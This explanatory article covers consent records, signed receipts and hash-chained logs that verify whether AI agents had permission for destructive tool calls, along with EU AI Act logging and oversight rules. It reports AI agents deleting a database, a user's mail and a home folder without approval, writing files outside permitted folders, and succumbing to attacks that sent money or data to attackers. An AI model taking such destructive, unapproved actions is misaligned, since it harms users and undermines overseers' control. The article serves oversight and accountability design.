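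One rule requires every call to a tool that the company considers destructive, and has listed as such, to have an earlier permission record for the same session, call, tool and inputs. Permission to delete `vol-50977` would therefore not cover `vol-48213`. The program around the model writes these records, and the design assumes that the agent can't forge them.

Hua and colleagues argue that this rule would have identified the Replit deletion as a violation if the database tool had been on the list. It could also have identified each deletion from Yue's inbox if OpenClaw had recorded her consent and used a dedicated tool to delete mail. Permission can come from a standing rule or a person, so the record should include its source. Otherwise, a forgotten "always allow" setting would look like a considered approval.

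Across three benchmarks, the system detected 63.6% of 709 runs with violations. The detection rate rose to 79.8% after the researchers changed the software around the agents to record more information, while false alarms rose from 6.7% to 7.4% of harmless runs. These totals are a poor measure of how well the system detects missing consent, because 427 of the 709 runs were successful attacks of other kinds, such as sending money or private information to an attacker.

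A more relevant benchmark tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, which were supposed to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. At first the system detected only 49 of 274 runs with violations (18%), because fixed rules have trouble interpreting a customer's "yes" in a conversation. After the researchers added a tool that recorded a few details, including the customer's approval of the exact change, the system detected 164 (60%). The approval record contributed to 136 of those detections. The agents used two small models, and three AI models supplied the labels, which matched human judgement in 27 of 30 sampled runs. Even so, the improvement is large enough to show that consent should go into a structured record and not just a chat.

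The company keeps the records and loses money if they reveal a violation, so it has a reason to delete them. Hua and colleagues' software therefore sends the user a signed digest after every record. In one test, an agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the company removed that record before publishing its digests. The verifier found no violation without the user's signed digest, but ruled for the user with it. Before running each tool call, the software also signs an announcement of the call and waits for the user's program to store it. All this recording took less than 80 milliseconds per call.

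### The limits of a shell command

Hua and colleagues' system can check that a user approved the exact text of a shell command, but not what the command did. They cite a case from July 2026 in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol incorrectly filled in `$HOME`, the variable for the user's home folder. It then ran `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, on the home folder. If the user had approved that command's text, the call would have matched the permission record and satisfied the rule.

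Classifying the whole shell as a destructive tool would require permission even for harmless commands, such as listing a folder. If a harmless command ran without permission, the system would report a violation even though nothing was lost. A dedicated deletion tool avoids both problems because its parameters name the target. Where the agent must use a shell, the receipt needs separate evidence of the effects, such as the file changes that Caper records.

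The shop's deletion was an API request that named one volume, so its receipt can show both what the engineer approved and what was deleted.

### Keeping evidence and deleting sensitive data

A receipt can preserve the data that an action was meant to remove. Suppose a customer asks the shop to delete her account, and the reviewer's snapshot includes her name and email address. The snapshot still identifies her after the account is gone. If those details were in the hash chain, removing them would break the chain.

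Redacting details before hashing protects best against a leak, but a later investigator can't recover a detail that turns out to matter. Limiting access preserves the full evidence for the few people who need it, but an intruder might still reach it.

The third option is to put only digests in the chain and keep the details in separate storage, where the shop can delete them on a fixed date. Deleting them leaves the chain intact. A digest can still show that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the evidence from it once the last copy is gone. Hua and colleagues keep full records off the public ledger for this reason and publish only digests.

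Msebenzi's format stores digests of file contents and tool parameters but keeps file paths and shell commands as readable text, so a password typed into a command would become a permanent part of the chain. It also hashes parameters without adding a random value, so short ones are easy to guess. The shop should add a random value and later delete it together with the details, so that nobody can use the remaining digest to guess the parameters.

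For most destructive actions, it is best to redact secrets, restrict access to the remaining details and put only their digests in the hash chain. The record's deletion date should depend on how long a mistake could go unnoticed. Hua and colleagues generally give users 30 days after a session closes to report a violation, and they require a company to pay if it can't produce its records for a claim. Thirty days would be too short for the shop, which might not notice the loss of a volume of old orders until its accounts are due.

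### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging and human oversight duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, apply to high-risk systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two groups of these systems. The first is AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. The second is AI used for specified purposes in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education.

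An agent that manages an online shop's storage would normally belong to neither group. Even in critical digital infrastructure, the category covers only safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, exclude from the definition of a safety component systems meant solely for functions such as automation or service efficiency.

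The amendment also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't require hash chains or, for most systems, any particular fields. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The six-month minimum therefore doesn't always justify keeping personal data.

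Neither the logging rule nor the oversight rule requires a person to approve every action. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can, in proportion to the risk, understand and monitor them, override or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, comes closest to an approval gate. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

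The choice of oversight method is otherwise largely open. If a high-risk agent can permanently delete data in nine seconds, a person would usually press a stop button too late, so requiring approval beforehand may be the most practical way to meet the requirement.
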